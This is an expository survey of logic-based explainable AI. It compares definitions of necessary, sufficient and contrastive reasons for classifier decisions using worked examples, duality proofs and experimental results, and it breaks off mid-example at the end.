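# Necessary reasons for a classifier's decision: when a reason says how to change the outcome and when it says only that some change would

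## What it means for part of an input to be necessary to a decision

A part of the input is a necessary reason for a classifier's decision if changing that part can change the decision. The idea comes from explainable artificial intelligence, the study of why machine-learning models produce their outputs, and specifically from a branch that treats models as logical objects and proves its explanations correct. Since 2020, researchers in this branch have proposed several definitions of a necessary reason, which differ in what they mean by "can". Some require only that at least one change to the part alters the decision, while others require that every change does. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, object that reasons of the weaker sort are in general "of no use to a human user", because someone who wants a different outcome learns that a suitable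 change exists but has to guess which one.

### Classifiers, instances and literals

A classifier is a function that takes a value for each of several features and returns one class from a finite set. A bank's classifier might take an applicant's income, age and debts and return "approve" or "decline". The classifier may be a decision tree, a neural network or a table of probabilities, and for this kind of explanation it does not matter which. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives the example of a probabilistic classifier that takes the results of three medical tests and returns "pregnant" when the probability of pregnancy reaches 0.90. A small decision graph, which is a flow chart with one test at each step, returns the same class as the probabilistic classifier for each of the eight combinations of results. The two are identical as functions, so whatever explains a decision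 of one explains the same decision of the other.

A feature's domain is the set of values it can take. A binary feature has two values and a many-valued feature has more. We can often treat a numerical feature, such as the length of a film, as a many-valued one. For example, one of Darwiche's decision trees compares a person's age only with the thresholds 18 and 40, so it treats all ages between them alike, and three age ranges can replace the individual ages.

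An instance is one complete input, with a value for every feature. A literal is one feature paired with one value, such as "temperature is hot", so an instance is a set of literals, one for each feature. Flipping a decision means changing the class that the classifier assigns to an instance. The number of possible instances is the product of the sizes of the features' domains. Three binary features give eight instances, so the whole classifier fits in a table with eight rows. A black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 binary features and more than 10<sup>77</sup> instances. Nobody could write down a table that large, although it still exists in principle (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026, *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*).

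### Two questions, two kinds of reason

A person affected by a decision may want to know why it was made, or what would have to differ for the outcome to change. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) call these the "Why?" and "Why Not?" questions in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. The answers can involve different parts of the instance.

A sufficient reason explains why the classifier made its decision. It is a minimal part of the instance that fixes the decision whatever the other features are, and many authors call it an abductive explanation. "Minimal" means that no literal can be dropped, so an instance can have several sufficient reasons, of different sizes. A sufficient reason can be very small. In an example that Darwiche reproduces, a neural network classifies a 16-by-16 image as the digit 0, and three white pixels form a sufficient reason because the network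 will classify any image with those three pixels white as a 0, whatever the other 253 look like.

A necessary reason answers the question "Why not?" by identifying the part of the instance that must change for the decision to change. Amgoud and Cooper give the example of Alice, a loan applicant whose income is $20,000 and whom the classifier rejects. It would have accepted her if her income had been $35,000. That statement is a counterfactual explanation because it gives the new value that would change the decision. A necessary reason contains only literals that are already true of Alice's application, here "income is $20,000". It identifies what to change but not what to change it to, and the dispute over its usefulness comes from that omission.

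(There is a trap in the vocabulary. Amgoud and Cooper use "sufficient reason" for a set of new values that leads to a different class, which is close to what most people would call a counterfactual explanation. In the rest of this literature the phrase has the older sense, a part of the instance that holds the decision in place.)

Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, call a feature necessary when it belongs to every sufficient reason for the decision. In their example, a recommender accepts a film that is 90 minutes long, has a rating of 0.85, dates from 2005 and is not historical. The sufficient reasons are the length together with the rating, and the length together with the year, so the length is necessary. If the film stayed accepted at every length while its rating, year and genre stayed the same, those three features would fix the decision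 on their own, and some sufficient reason would leave out the length. Since no sufficient reason does, at least one other length must get the film rejected, though not necessarily every other length.

### Where to take a friend

Amgoud and Cooper have a small example in which this gap is easy to see. A classifier chooses an outing for a friend from two features, the temperature and the friend's favourite activity, each with three values. On hot days it chooses the beach. It chooses the mountain if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it chooses the cinema. The complete classifier has nine rows:

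| Temperature | Favourite activity | Outing |
|---|---|---|
| hot | climbing | beach |
| hot | reading | beach |
| hot | skiing | beach |
| mild | climbing | mountain |
| mild | reading | cinema |
| mild | skiing | cinema |
| freezing | climbing | cinema |
| freezing | reading | cinema |
| freezing | skiing | mountain |

The instance "freezing, reading" gets the cinema. If only the temperature changes, hot switches the decision to the beach, while mild leaves it at the cinema. If only the activity changes, skiing switches the decision to the mountain, while climbing leaves it at the cinema. So each feature has a change that alters the decision and another that doesn't.

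Three of the four ways to change both features at once flip the decision, but the fourth, "mild, skiing", also gives cinema. So there is no part of this instance, whether one literal or both, for which every change flips the decision. If a necessary reason needs only at least one change that flips the decision, the instance has two, the temperature alone and the activity alone.

Ordinary language blurs the difference between saying that any change to part of an input would alter the decision and saying that some change would. Amgoud and Cooper express a necessary reason as a sentence of the form "If it were not the case that E, the decision would have been different". If E is "it is freezing", most people would take the sentence to mean that any other weather would have led to a decision not to go to the cinema. That is false, because the decision would have been the same in mild weather.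 Only the weaker claim is true, that some other weather would have changed it.

In some other rows, every change to a given feature alone has the same effect. For "hot, climbing", both of the other temperatures flip the decision and neither of the other activities does, so only the temperature matters. For "mild, climbing", every change to either feature alone flips the decision. Changing both features together does not always flip it, because "freezing, skiing" is also a mountain row. Under the "every change" reading, then, a larger part of the instance can be a worse reason than a smaller one.

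Pairing each of the nine instances with each of its two features gives eighteen cases. In nine of them every new value flips the decision, and in three none does (these are the activities on hot days). The gap occurs in the remaining six, where one new value flips the decision and the other does not. All six belong to instances that get the cinema. In each, two of the feature's three values lead to the same class and the third leads to another, and the instance has one of the two matching values.

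### Why binary features hide the problem

If we remove mild weather and climbing, each feature has two values. "Freezing, reading" still gets the cinema, but changing the temperature to hot flips the decision, and so does changing the activity to skiing. If we instead remove hot weather and skiing, changing either feature alone doesn't flip the decision, but changing both gives "mild, climbing" and the mountain. In both versions, there is only one way to change any given set of features, so if some change to that set flips the decision, every change to it does.

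The same holds for any number of binary features. The number of ways to give new values to all the features in a set is the product, over those features, of the domain size minus one. For binary features that is one times one times one, however long the list. With larger domains it grows quickly. Darwiche describes a patient, Lara, who has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A, and whom a classifier flags for a disease. Her weight and blood type together form a necessary reason in the "at least one change" sense. Weight has two other values and blood type has three, which makes six combined changes, and three of the six flip the decision. An underweight Lara with blood type O would escape the flag; an underweight Lara with type AB would not. (It is right to count only the changes that alter both features. A flip that left one of them alone would show that the reason was larger than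 it needed to be.)

Amgoud and Cooper accept this, noting that the weaker reasons already meet the stronger standard when all features are binary. The running example of the 2020 paper on "Why?" and "Why Not?" questions is about whether a user will read or skip a book, and its four features are all binary, so the weaker reasons are harmless there. If the necessary reason for "reads" is that the book is short, the reader of the explanation knows that the alternative is a long book. But Ji and Darwiche (2023) point out in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* that researchers quite commonly apply the same kind of explanation to classifiers whose features have more than two values.

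Replacing the single temperature feature with three yes-or-no features ("is it hot?", "is it mild?", "is it freezing?") does not remove the need to choose between changes. Turning only "freezing" from yes to no describes a day with no temperature. To describe a possible day, one must also turn either "hot" or "mild" to yes, and only one of those options changes the decision.

### Some change or every change, one instance or a whole class

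A single word often determines whether a definition refers to some change or every change. Ji and Darwiche describe an ordinary necessary reason as a minimal part of the instance that will flip the decision "if changed appropriately", where "appropriately" means that some changes will flip it but others may not. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva distinguish features that only enable a change of prediction from explanations that guarantee one. The contrastive explanation of 2020 requires only that some change flip the decision, while what Amgoud and Cooper call a sceptical necessary reason requires that every change do so.

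Definitions also differ in whether they explain one instance or a whole class. The reasons given above for "freezing, reading" are all local, because they concern only that row and the rows reachable by changing it. A global reason concerns all the instances of a class together. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, take it to be a condition that every instance of the class meets. People who want to be in the class must therefore meet the condition, and people who want to avoid the class can do so by breaking it. Such a condition can also reveal a bias, as in their example of a classifier that gives loans only to men.

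In the outings example, every beach row is hot. "Temperature is hot" is therefore what Amgoud and Cooper call a core literal of the beach class, and a day that is not hot is never classified as a beach day. A global reason therefore always has the "every change" guarantee. A definition of a reason for a single instance may or may not require that guarantee.

A reason can have the "every change" guarantee without being global. With "mild, climbing", every change of temperature gives a decision other than the mountain, but mild weather is not required for the mountain in general, since the classifier also assigns the mountain to skiers when it is freezing. The two mountain rows have no literal in common, and neither do the four cinema rows. None of the cinema rows is hot, but "not hot" covers two values and so is not a literal. If a reason may contain only literals of the instance, somebody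 who gets the cinema on a freezing day with a friend who likes reading has no global reason and no reason with the "every change" guarantee, only the necessary reasons that Amgoud and Cooper consider useless.

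## The smallest set of features whose change can flip a decision, 2020

The two necessary reasons for "freezing, reading", the temperature alone and the activity alone, are contrastive explanations as Ignatiev and colleagues defined them in 2020. The term comes from philosophy. Peter Lipton's 1990 essay "Contrastive Explanation" is about questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, the foil, is what could have happened instead. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) reports Lipton's argument that a good answer contrasts the causes of P with the absence of corresponding causes of Q. Saying that an animal cannot fly doesn't explain why it is a cat and not a dog, because dogs cannot fly either.

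Tim Miller's 2019 survey of social-science research on explanation found that people explain their decisions to each other in this way. According to *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks* (2021), Miller also argued that contrastive explanations take less work, because it is easier to say why Q did not occur instead of P than to list every cause of P. Ignatiev and colleagues cite Miller for the question but simplify the foil, Q. In their basic definition, Q is any class other than the one the classifier assigned.

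### One quantifier apart

Suppose a classifier κ assigns the class c to an instance v. A set Y of features is a contrastive explanation of this decision if:

- there exists an instance x that has the same value as v for every feature outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c;
- no proper subset of Y has this property.

We can change the class by choosing new values for the features in Y and leaving all other features as they are, but changing only some of the features in Y is not enough.

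In the same notation, a sufficient reason is a minimal set X of features such that, for all instances x, if x matches v on every feature in X, then κ(x) = c. A set Y meets the "there exists" condition exactly when the features outside Y fail the "for all" condition, because one instance that matches v on those features but gets another class proves that they don't fix the decision.

Ignatiev and colleagues write the definition with literals instead of features, which makes no difference because v supplies the values. Darwiche calls the same object a necessary reason. The definition requires only that some choice of values for the features changes the prediction, but some later wording makes this easy to miss. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) describes a minimal set of features that suffices to change the prediction if the features may take "some arbitrary value",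 which could sound as if any value would do.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) illustrates the difference with a classifier that decides whether an animal is a dolphin by applying four rules in order. An animal with gills is not a dolphin; otherwise, one with many teeth is; otherwise, one of length 4 is not; and any other animal is. Lengths can be 3, 4 or 5. The classifier calls an animal with no gills, few teeth and a length of 5 a dolphin. Length alone is a contrastive explanation because changing it to 4 would flip the decision, even though changing it to 3 would not.

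### Why each kind of explanation determines the other

A hitting set of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them. It is minimal if no proper subset of it is also a hitting set. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the sufficient reasons for a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and that the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its sufficient reasons.

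The proof relies on the hitting-set relationship that Reiter proved for contradictions in 1987, in a theory of how to diagnose faulty systems. The literals of v contradict the statement "the class is not c", because the classifier assigns v to class c. A minimal set of these literals that still contradicts the statement is a sufficient reason, and a minimal set whose removal ends the contradiction is a contrastive explanation.

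There is also a direct proof, along the lines of the lemmas in *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023):

1. Let X be a sufficient reason and Y a contrastive explanation. If they had no feature in common, some instance would keep every feature in X and still get another class, so X would not fix the decision. They must therefore overlap.
2. Let X be any set that hits every contrastive explanation, and suppose X does not fix the decision. Then some instance agrees with v on X and gets another class. The features on which it differs from v can flip the decision, so they include a contrastive explanation that X misses, which is a contradiction.
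3. Let Y be any set that hits every sufficient reason. The features outside Y then contain no sufficient reason, so they do not fix the decision, and some change to Y flips it.

A set of features therefore fixes the decision exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, and changing its features can flip the decision exactly when it shares a feature with every sufficient reason. The sufficient reasons are the minimal sets of the first kind, and the contrastive explanations are the minimal sets of the second kind.

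For "freezing, reading", the contrastive explanations are {temperature} and {activity}. Only a set with both features hits both explanations, so the theorem gives one sufficient reason, {temperature, activity}. The table of outings confirms this: a freezing day can lead to the mountain, and a friend who likes reading can go to the beach, so neither feature alone guarantees the cinema. Conversely, the minimal hitting sets of the single set {temperature, activity} are the two contrastive explanations, {temperature} and {activity}.

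"Mild, climbing" has the same two contrastive explanations and the same sufficient reason, although each of its features has the "every change" guarantee. So even complete lists of both kinds of explanation do not show whether that guarantee holds.

The theorem also reveals a slip in the paper that introduced it. In the paper's book example, the user skips long books, as well as short ones that follow up an old thread and have an unknown author, and reads everything else. For a short book with a new thread and a known author, Ignatiev and colleagues give "short, new thread" as the only sufficient reason. But the contrastive explanations are the length alone, and the thread and author together. These have two minimal hitting sets, length with thread and length with author, so "short, known author" must also be a sufficient reason, and the user does read every short book by a known author.

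It also follows that a single feature is a contrastive explanation exactly when it belongs to every sufficient reason. Capdevielle and Cifuentes call such features necessary.

### Dropping one feature at a time

Adding features to Y preserves the "there exists" property. If x has the original values outside Y, it also has them outside any larger set containing Y, so the same x still serves as proof. Adding features can make the "every change" property fail, as it does for "mild, climbing".

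This makes minimality easy to check. If Y loses the property when we drop any one of its features, it also loses it when we drop several, so there is no need to test every subset. The algorithm needs a solver, a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. It works as follows:

1. Start with all the features in Y, so that every feature is free to change.
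2. Fix one feature at its original value and query the solver: does any instance with the fixed values get a class other than c?
3. If the answer is yes, leave the feature fixed and drop it from Y. If it is no, free the feature again and keep it in Y.
4. Go on to the next feature until each has had one turn.

One pass is enough because a "no" cannot become a "yes" as Y shrinks, so n features take n queries. Amgoud and Cooper give the same upper limit for binary features and prove that the task is NP-hard, so some of the queries may be slow. Ignatiev and colleagues note that other methods can find a contrastive explanation in a logarithmic number of queries, whereas the known methods for finding a sufficient reason need a linear number in the worst case.

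Suppose the instance is "freezing, reading" and we fix the temperature first. The solver finds "freezing, skiing", for which the decision is the mountain, so we drop the temperature from Y. If we then fix the activity too, only the original instance is left, so the solver can't find one with a different decision, and the activity stays in Y. The result is {activity}. If we had fixed the activity first, the solver would have found "hot, reading", and the result would have been {temperature}.

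Each "yes" comes with a concrete instance, because a solver shows that a formula can be true by producing values that make it true. The last instance found keeps the value of every feature outside the final Y and must change every feature in Y, since otherwise Y would not be minimal. The explanation {activity} omits the new value, "skiing", but anyone who computed the explanation this way already has it. Amgoud and Cooper's criticism that such a reason is useless therefore applies to the reason without this instance.

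(Amgoud and Cooper's own list for this instance is incomplete. When they apply a version of the definition that includes the new values, they list only the change to hot, but the change to skiing qualifies too.)

The flipped instance may not have the class the person wants. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore describe a targeted version, in which each query requires a chosen class instead of any class other than c. The only targeted explanation for "freezing, reading" is {activity} if the friend wants the mountain and {temperature} if the friend wants the beach. The duality theorem covers only the basic version. For example, the minimal hitting set of the mountain explanation is {activity}, but "reading" guarantees only that the outing is not the mountain, since reading on a hot day would lead to the beach.

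Another variant limits how far the changed input may be from the original. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) shows that the duality still holds under this limit, and that a contrastive explanation exists whenever there is an adversarial example, an input within the limit that gets a different class. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) adds algorithms that list these explanations and find the smallest ones.

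### What the 2020 experiments measured

Ignatiev and colleagues used the duality to list every explanation of a decision. Their program generates a minimal set of features that includes at least one from each contrastive explanation found so far, and a solver checks whether the values of these features guarantee the decision. If they do, the set is a sufficient reason. If they don't, the solver returns an instance with another class, and the program extracts a new contrastive explanation from it. The search ends when there are no new sets to try.

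They tested this on six public datasets, with one model for each. The models were ensembles of decision trees built with the XGBoost library, with 50 trees per class and a depth of 3. The tasks were to predict income (Adult), bad loans (Lending), reoffending (Recidivism and Compas), credit risk (German) and spam (Spambase). The program listed every explanation of both kinds for every instance:

| Dataset | Instances | Contrastive explanations per instance | Their average size | Sufficient reasons per instance | Their average size | Seconds per instance |
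|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5,579 | 11.9 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Lending | 4,414 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 21.1 | 2.6 | 16.4 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| Compas | 778 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| German | 1,000 | 66.8 | 3.6 | 59.2 | 7.5 | 16.9 |
| Spambase | 2,344 | 10.6 | 2.3 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 2.9 |

Contrastive explanations were shorter and more numerous on all six datasets. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that users may prefer them because short explanations are easier to interpret, but they did not test this on people. They report an average running time of a couple of seconds at most, which fits every dataset except German, where the slowest instance took 193 seconds. They did not measure what share of the possible changes to each set of features flips the decision.

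*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that, for a single decision tree with binary features, an algorithm can find all the contrastive explanations of a decision in polynomial time. Using them to find the smallest sufficient reason means finding their smallest hitting set, which is NP-hard. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can do this in practice, often faster than a direct search.

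The 2020 paper also has two image experiments, whose features have many values. In one, an XGBoost model with 100 trees of depth 6 classified handwritten digits as real or as fakes made by a neural network, and was right on 80% of the test images. Each image had 784 pixels with 16 possible brightness levels. For one real 6, many pixels near the edge of the image were contrastive explanations on their own. This is probably because the fakes often have a few grey pixels at the edge and real digits rarely do, so the model had learned to use such pixels to detect fakes. A single-pixel explanation means only that at least one of the other 15 brightness levels flips the decision, and the paper's heatmaps do not show which.

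Ignatiev and colleagues then compared these explanations with SHAP, a widely used method that scores how much each feature contributes to a prediction. For each of 100 images, they collected the pixels in the 100 smallest contrastive explanations, about 60 pixels on average, and compared them with the same number of top-scoring SHAP pixels. The overlap was 40%. In a similar test with a model that distinguished 3s from 5s, using about 38 pixels per image, the overlap was 60%. Pixels picked at random would overlap by about 8% in the first test and 5% in the second. That baseline is probably too low, because a pixel that none of the model's trees test cannot appear in a contrastive explanation and should get no weight from SHAP either.

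### The definition in modal logic

*A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021; journal version 2023) expresses the same idea in modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. In its notation, [X]φ means that φ is true of every instance that keeps the features in X unchanged, and ⟨X⟩φ means that φ is true of at least one such instance.

A set λ of literals is then a contrastive explanation of the class c if it meets three conditions. First, the literals in λ are true of the instance. Second, with all features outside λ unchanged, the class can be other than c (angle brackets). Third, if any one feature of λ also stays unchanged, the class is necessarily c (square brackets). The third condition makes λ minimal, and checking one feature at a time is enough for the same reason as in the deletion algorithm.

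Liu and Lorini's example is another loan applicant called Alice, who is employed, rents a flat in the city centre and is not male. The classifier accepts employed applicants who are male or own property, so it rejects her. "Not male" and "not an owner" are each a contrastive explanation, and together they form the sufficient reason. Liu and Lorini also use the definition to detect bias. They call a decision biased exactly when it has a contrastive explanation made up only of protected features, such as gender.

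The input features in this logic are all binary, although there can be more than two classes. Liu and Lorini say in one place that changing the features "may" change the class, and in another that changing Alice's gender "necessarily" does. Both statements are correct when the inputs are binary. Amgoud and Cooper group Liu and Lorini's reasons with those of Ignatiev and colleagues as useless in the general case, but Liu and Lorini's definition does not cover that case.

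Their framework does allow its user to exclude impossible instances, such as a pregnant man. This gives a way to handle many-valued features. Suppose we describe the outings with six yes-or-no features, one for each temperature and activity, and exclude every instance that doesn't have exactly one of each. Liu and Lorini don't consider this example, but by their definition "freezing, reading" now has three contrastive explanations:

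- "freezing, not hot", which corresponds to a change to hot weather;
- "reading, not skiing", which corresponds to a change to skiing;
- "freezing, not mild, reading, not climbing", which corresponds to a change to mild weather and climbing together.

The explanations are longer, but each one identifies the new values.

### Adding the foil back

Lipton's question had a specific foil, and the answer compared two cases. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, warned against giving one complete explanation of P and another of Q, because that is longer and less relevant than explaining the difference. Geibinger and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem. Given an instance that is P and not Q, they look for three formulas, θ, θ′ and a shared context χ. Together, θ and χ explain why the instance is P and not Q, while θ′ and χ describe a case that would be Q and not P. The total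 length must be as small as possible, and among equally short answers, the one with the longest shared context is preferred.

In their example, a classifier calls any bird with a beak pouch a pelican. It calls a bird a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. One large white bird has a pouch, webbed feet and no grey wing. The pouch alone is a contrastive explanation, in the 2020 sense, of why this bird is a pelican and not something else. If the question is why it is not a seagull, the smallest change that would make it one involves two features, since the bird would have to lose its pouch and be small.

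Geibinger and colleagues consider a version of their problem in which θ and χ must together describe the whole instance. They prove that if all the features are binary and the foil is "not P", the literals that change form a contrastive explanation, in the 2020 sense, with the fewest possible features. The 2020 definition requires only that no feature be superfluous. In the book example, it therefore accepts both the length alone and the pair of thread and author, whereas the 2025 version accepts only the length. The 2025 version also includes the new values, in θ′.

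This requires more computation. Deciding whether there is an answer of at most a given length is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for most of the problems Geibinger and colleagues define. Solving such a problem means determining whether some choice works in every case, so a single ordinary solver query is not generally enough. They still ran their program on small decision trees for three standard datasets. One tree classified an iris as versicolor because its petals were between 2.45 and 4.75 cm long and at most 1.65 cm wide. The paper's text says that longer petals would have made it virginica, but its formulas change the width instead. Under those formulas, changing only the length condition leaves the flower versicolor. With the length still between 2.45 and 4.75 cm, every width above 1.65 cm gives virginica.

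## Necessary reasons drawn from the complete reason, 2020 to 2022

In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues proved that a contrastive explanation shares at least one feature with every sufficient reason. The same year, Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, defined a narrower notion for Boolean classifiers, which have yes-or-no features and two classes. They call a literal of the instance a characteristic, and a characteristic is necessary for a decision if it appears in every sufficient reason for that decision.

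### What all the sufficient reasons share

Their case study is a college admissions classifier with five features: whether an applicant passed the entrance exam, is applying for the first time, has good grades, has work experience and comes from a rich hometown. The classifier admits applicants who passed the exam and are either first-time applicants with good grades or work experience, or repeat applicants from a rich hometown. It also admits anyone with good grades, work experience and a rich hometown, even if they did not pass the exam.

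Three applicants all passed the exam and have good grades and work experience. The classifier admits all three, but for different sets of reasons:

| Applicant | First time? | Rich hometown? | Sufficient reasons | Necessary characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | no | yes | exam, grades, hometown; exam, work, hometown; exam, repeat applicant, hometown; grades, work, hometown | hometown |
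| Robin | yes | yes | exam, first time, grades; exam, first time, work; exam, grades, hometown; exam, work, hometown; grades, work, hometown | none |
| April | yes | no | exam, first time, grades; exam, first time, work | exam, first time |

(Luna is the name that Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, give to an applicant whom Darwiche and Hirth call Scott.)

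No characteristic appears in all five of Robin's sufficient reasons, so the set of necessary characteristics is empty. Robin could lose the place by failing the exam and having poor grades, for example, but no single change would be enough.

Darwiche and Hirth use the term "necessary reason" more strictly, only when a decision has a single sufficient reason. None of the three applicants has a necessary reason in this sense. April would have one if she had no work experience, because the exam, the first application and the good grades would then be her only sufficient reason. Darwiche and Hirth accept saying that the classifier admitted someone "because" of certain characteristics only if the decision has a necessary reason.

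If a feature belongs to every sufficient reason, as the length of the film does in Capdevielle and Cifuentes's example, at least one other value of that feature must flip the decision. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so changing any one necessary characteristic is certain to flip a Boolean decision, provided that nothing else changes. For example, April would lose her place if she failed the exam.

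The guarantee fails when several necessary characteristics change at once, because the changes can cancel out. Darwiche and Hirth give the example of a classifier that outputs yes when Z is true and X and Y are either both true or both false. If all three are true, the only sufficient reason is {X, Y, Z}, and changing any one of them flips the decision. Changing both X and Y leaves the decision at yes, because they still have the same value. Darwiche and Hirth prove that whenever a decision stays the same after necessary characteristics change, the old and new instances have no sufficient reason in common.

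Amgoud and Cooper criticise a necessary reason defined as the intersection of all the parts of an instance that guarantee its class, which is the same set. They point out that each decision has only one such set, that it may be empty, and that removing it does not always change the decision. In their view, it does not give users enough information to know how to change the prediction, so it is not a counterfactual explanation.

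They are right about the set as a whole. If a classifier outputs yes exactly when X and Y agree, and both are true, then changing both leaves the decision at yes. But Darwiche and Hirth prove a guarantee about changing one member of the set at a time. For yes-or-no features, each member gives a full instruction for flipping the decision, which is to change that feature and leave the rest alone.

That only partly answers the criticism. Robin gets no instruction, and the guarantee holds only if each feature has just one other value. In the outings example, the only sufficient reason for "freezing, reading" contains both literals, so both are necessary, yet a change to mild weather still leads to the cinema.

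Empty sets may be uncommon in practice. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* reports how many features belong to every sufficient reason, for decision trees trained on 90 public datasets. Across the twelve datasets in its results table, the median number of such features per instance ranged from 3 to 16. A typical decision would therefore flip if any one of several features changed. Some of these changes may be impossible, however, because the learning algorithm made its yes-or-no features by comparing numbers with thresholds. For example, changing only a 50-year-old's answer to "aged 18 or under?" would describe someone who is 18 or under but not 40 or under.

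### The complete reason

Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason for a decision as the disjunction of all its sufficient reasons, meaning that at least one of them holds. Darwiche later defined it equivalently as the weakest formula that guarantees the class and is built from the instance's own literals using only "and" and "or". "Weakest" means true of as many instances as possible. Without the restriction to the instance's own literals, the weakest formula would describe the whole class, and every member would get the same explanation.

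Luna's case shows how to find it. Darwiche and Ji write the admissions classifier as five conditions, all of which an applicant must meet:

- passed the exam or has good grades;
- passed the exam or comes from a rich hometown;
- passed the exam or has work experience;
- is a first-time applicant or comes from a rich hometown;
- is a repeat applicant, has good grades or has work experience.

Only one literal in this list, "first-time applicant", is false of Luna. If we cross it out, the fourth condition becomes "comes from a rich hometown", which makes the second redundant. The four remaining conditions together are the complete reason for admitting Luna.

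The general operation behind this crossing-out is universal literal quantification. Darwiche and Pierre Marquis introduced it for Boolean logic in 2021 and suggested a version for features with more values, which Darwiche and Ji then worked out. Let Δ be a formula that describes a class, and let Δ|x be the formula that results from fixing feature X at the value x. If X has the values x₁ to xₙ, then quantifying xᵢ gives:

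∀xᵢ·Δ = (Δ|xᵢ) ∧ ⋀<sub>j≠i</sub> (xᵢ ∨ Δ|xⱼ)

An instance with the value xᵢ satisfies the new formula if it belongs to the class. An instance with a different value of X satisfies it only if it would belong to the class for every value of X. The operation therefore removes the members of the class that do not have the value xᵢ and would leave the class if X took some other value. Applying it to every literal of the instance, in any order, produces the complete reason.

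For "freezing, reading", we start with the four cinema days. Quantifying "freezing" removes the two mild days, because they would become beach days in hot weather. Quantifying "reading" then removes "freezing, climbing", because a friend who likes skiing would go to the mountain on a freezing day. Only "freezing, reading" remains, so the complete reason for the cinema is "freezing and reading".

### Prime implicates become necessary reasons

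An implicant of a formula is a conjunction of literals ("a and b and c") that guarantees the formula. An implicate is a disjunction of literals ("a or b or c") that the formula guarantees. An implicant or implicate is prime if removing any one of its literals would stop it from being one.

Darwiche and Hirth proved that the prime implicants of the complete reason are the sufficient reasons for the decision. Darwiche and Ji turned to the prime implicates and called them necessary reasons. Luna's can be read off her complete reason, since each of its four conditions is one:

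- {rich hometown};
- {exam, good grades};
- {exam, work experience};
- {repeat applicant, good grades, work experience}.

The complete reason holds only while at least one literal in each set is true. Violating a necessary reason requires changing all its literals. Luna's features are binary, so there is only one way to violate each of her necessary reasons, and each violation gets her rejected. If she did not come from a rich hometown, the only sufficient reason for her rejection would be that she is a repeat applicant whose hometown is not rich. For that reason, Darwiche and Ji call the decision to admit her biased.

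The term "necessary reason" had thus changed its meaning. In the 2020 sense a decision has at most one, and usually none. In the 2022 sense it can have many, and the necessary characteristics of 2020 are the necessary reasons that contain a single literal. Robin has none of those but has five necessary reasons with two literals each, such as {exam, good grades}. (Darwiche wrote in 2023 that the 2022 paper was the first to use the term, but he and Hirth had already defined it in the narrower sense.)

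Darwiche and Ji also proved that their necessary reasons are exactly the contrastive explanations of Ignatiev and colleagues. The complete reason becomes false when every sufficient reason has lost at least one literal. A disjunction of the instance's literals is therefore an implicate exactly when it contains a literal from each sufficient reason, and by hitting-set duality the minimal such sets are the contrastive explanations. Like a contrastive explanation, a necessary reason guarantees only that at least one way of changing its literals flips the decision.

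### The applicant with a medium grade average

Darwiche and Ji give a second admissions example, in which one feature has three values. The classifier uses an applicant's score on the SAT, a standardised test (below 1450 or not), grade point average or GPA (low, medium or high), essay (pass or fail) and interview (pass or fail). It rejects an applicant who has an SAT score below 1450 and a medium GPA and fails both the essay and the interview.

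There are two sufficient reasons for the rejection. One is the failed essay with the failed interview, and the other is the SAT score, the GPA and the failed interview. The three necessary reasons can be violated in four ways altogether:

| Necessary reason | Change | New decision |
|---|---|---|
| failed interview | pass the interview | admit |
| SAT below 1450, failed essay | score 1450 or more, pass the essay | admit |
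| medium GPA, failed essay | high GPA, pass the essay | admit |
| medium GPA, failed essay | low GPA, pass the essay | reject |

An applicant who reads "medium GPA, failed essay" as advice to do better at both, and follows it, will get in. But the reason does not include the direction of change, which the applicant infers from common knowledge about grades. Such an inference would not be possible for a feature such as blood type, whose values are not ordered from worse to better.

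Darwiche and Ji write that a necessary reason identifies a part of the instance that will flip the decision if someone alters it "properly". Minimality means that every feature in that part must change, but the reason "does not specify how to alter it (except for binary variables)". They wrote this four years before Amgoud and Cooper called such reasons useless in the general case. Both pairs accept that the new values are missing, but they disagree about how much that matters.

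### When the decision stays but its justification changes

Darwiche and Ji offer a guarantee that covers every violation of a necessary reason, but it is weaker than a guarantee that the decision will change. They call two instances congruent if the literals they share are enough to determine the class. Congruent instances get the same decision and share at least one sufficient reason. The complete reason is true of exactly the instances congruent to the one it explains.

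Violating a necessary reason makes the complete reason false, so the new instance can't be congruent to the old one. Either the decision is different or it is the same for a different reason. The applicant who passes the essay but has a low GPA is rejected again for a different reason. The old and new applications share only the low SAT score and the failed interview, and these alone do not justify a rejection, because an applicant with a high GPA and a passed essay would get in despite them. The new rejection depends on the low GPA, which the original application did not have.

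An abstract example from the same paper gives an idea of how much room this leaves. Three features X, Y and Z have three values each, which makes 27 instances. An instance is in the class if it meets three conditions:

- X is not x₁;
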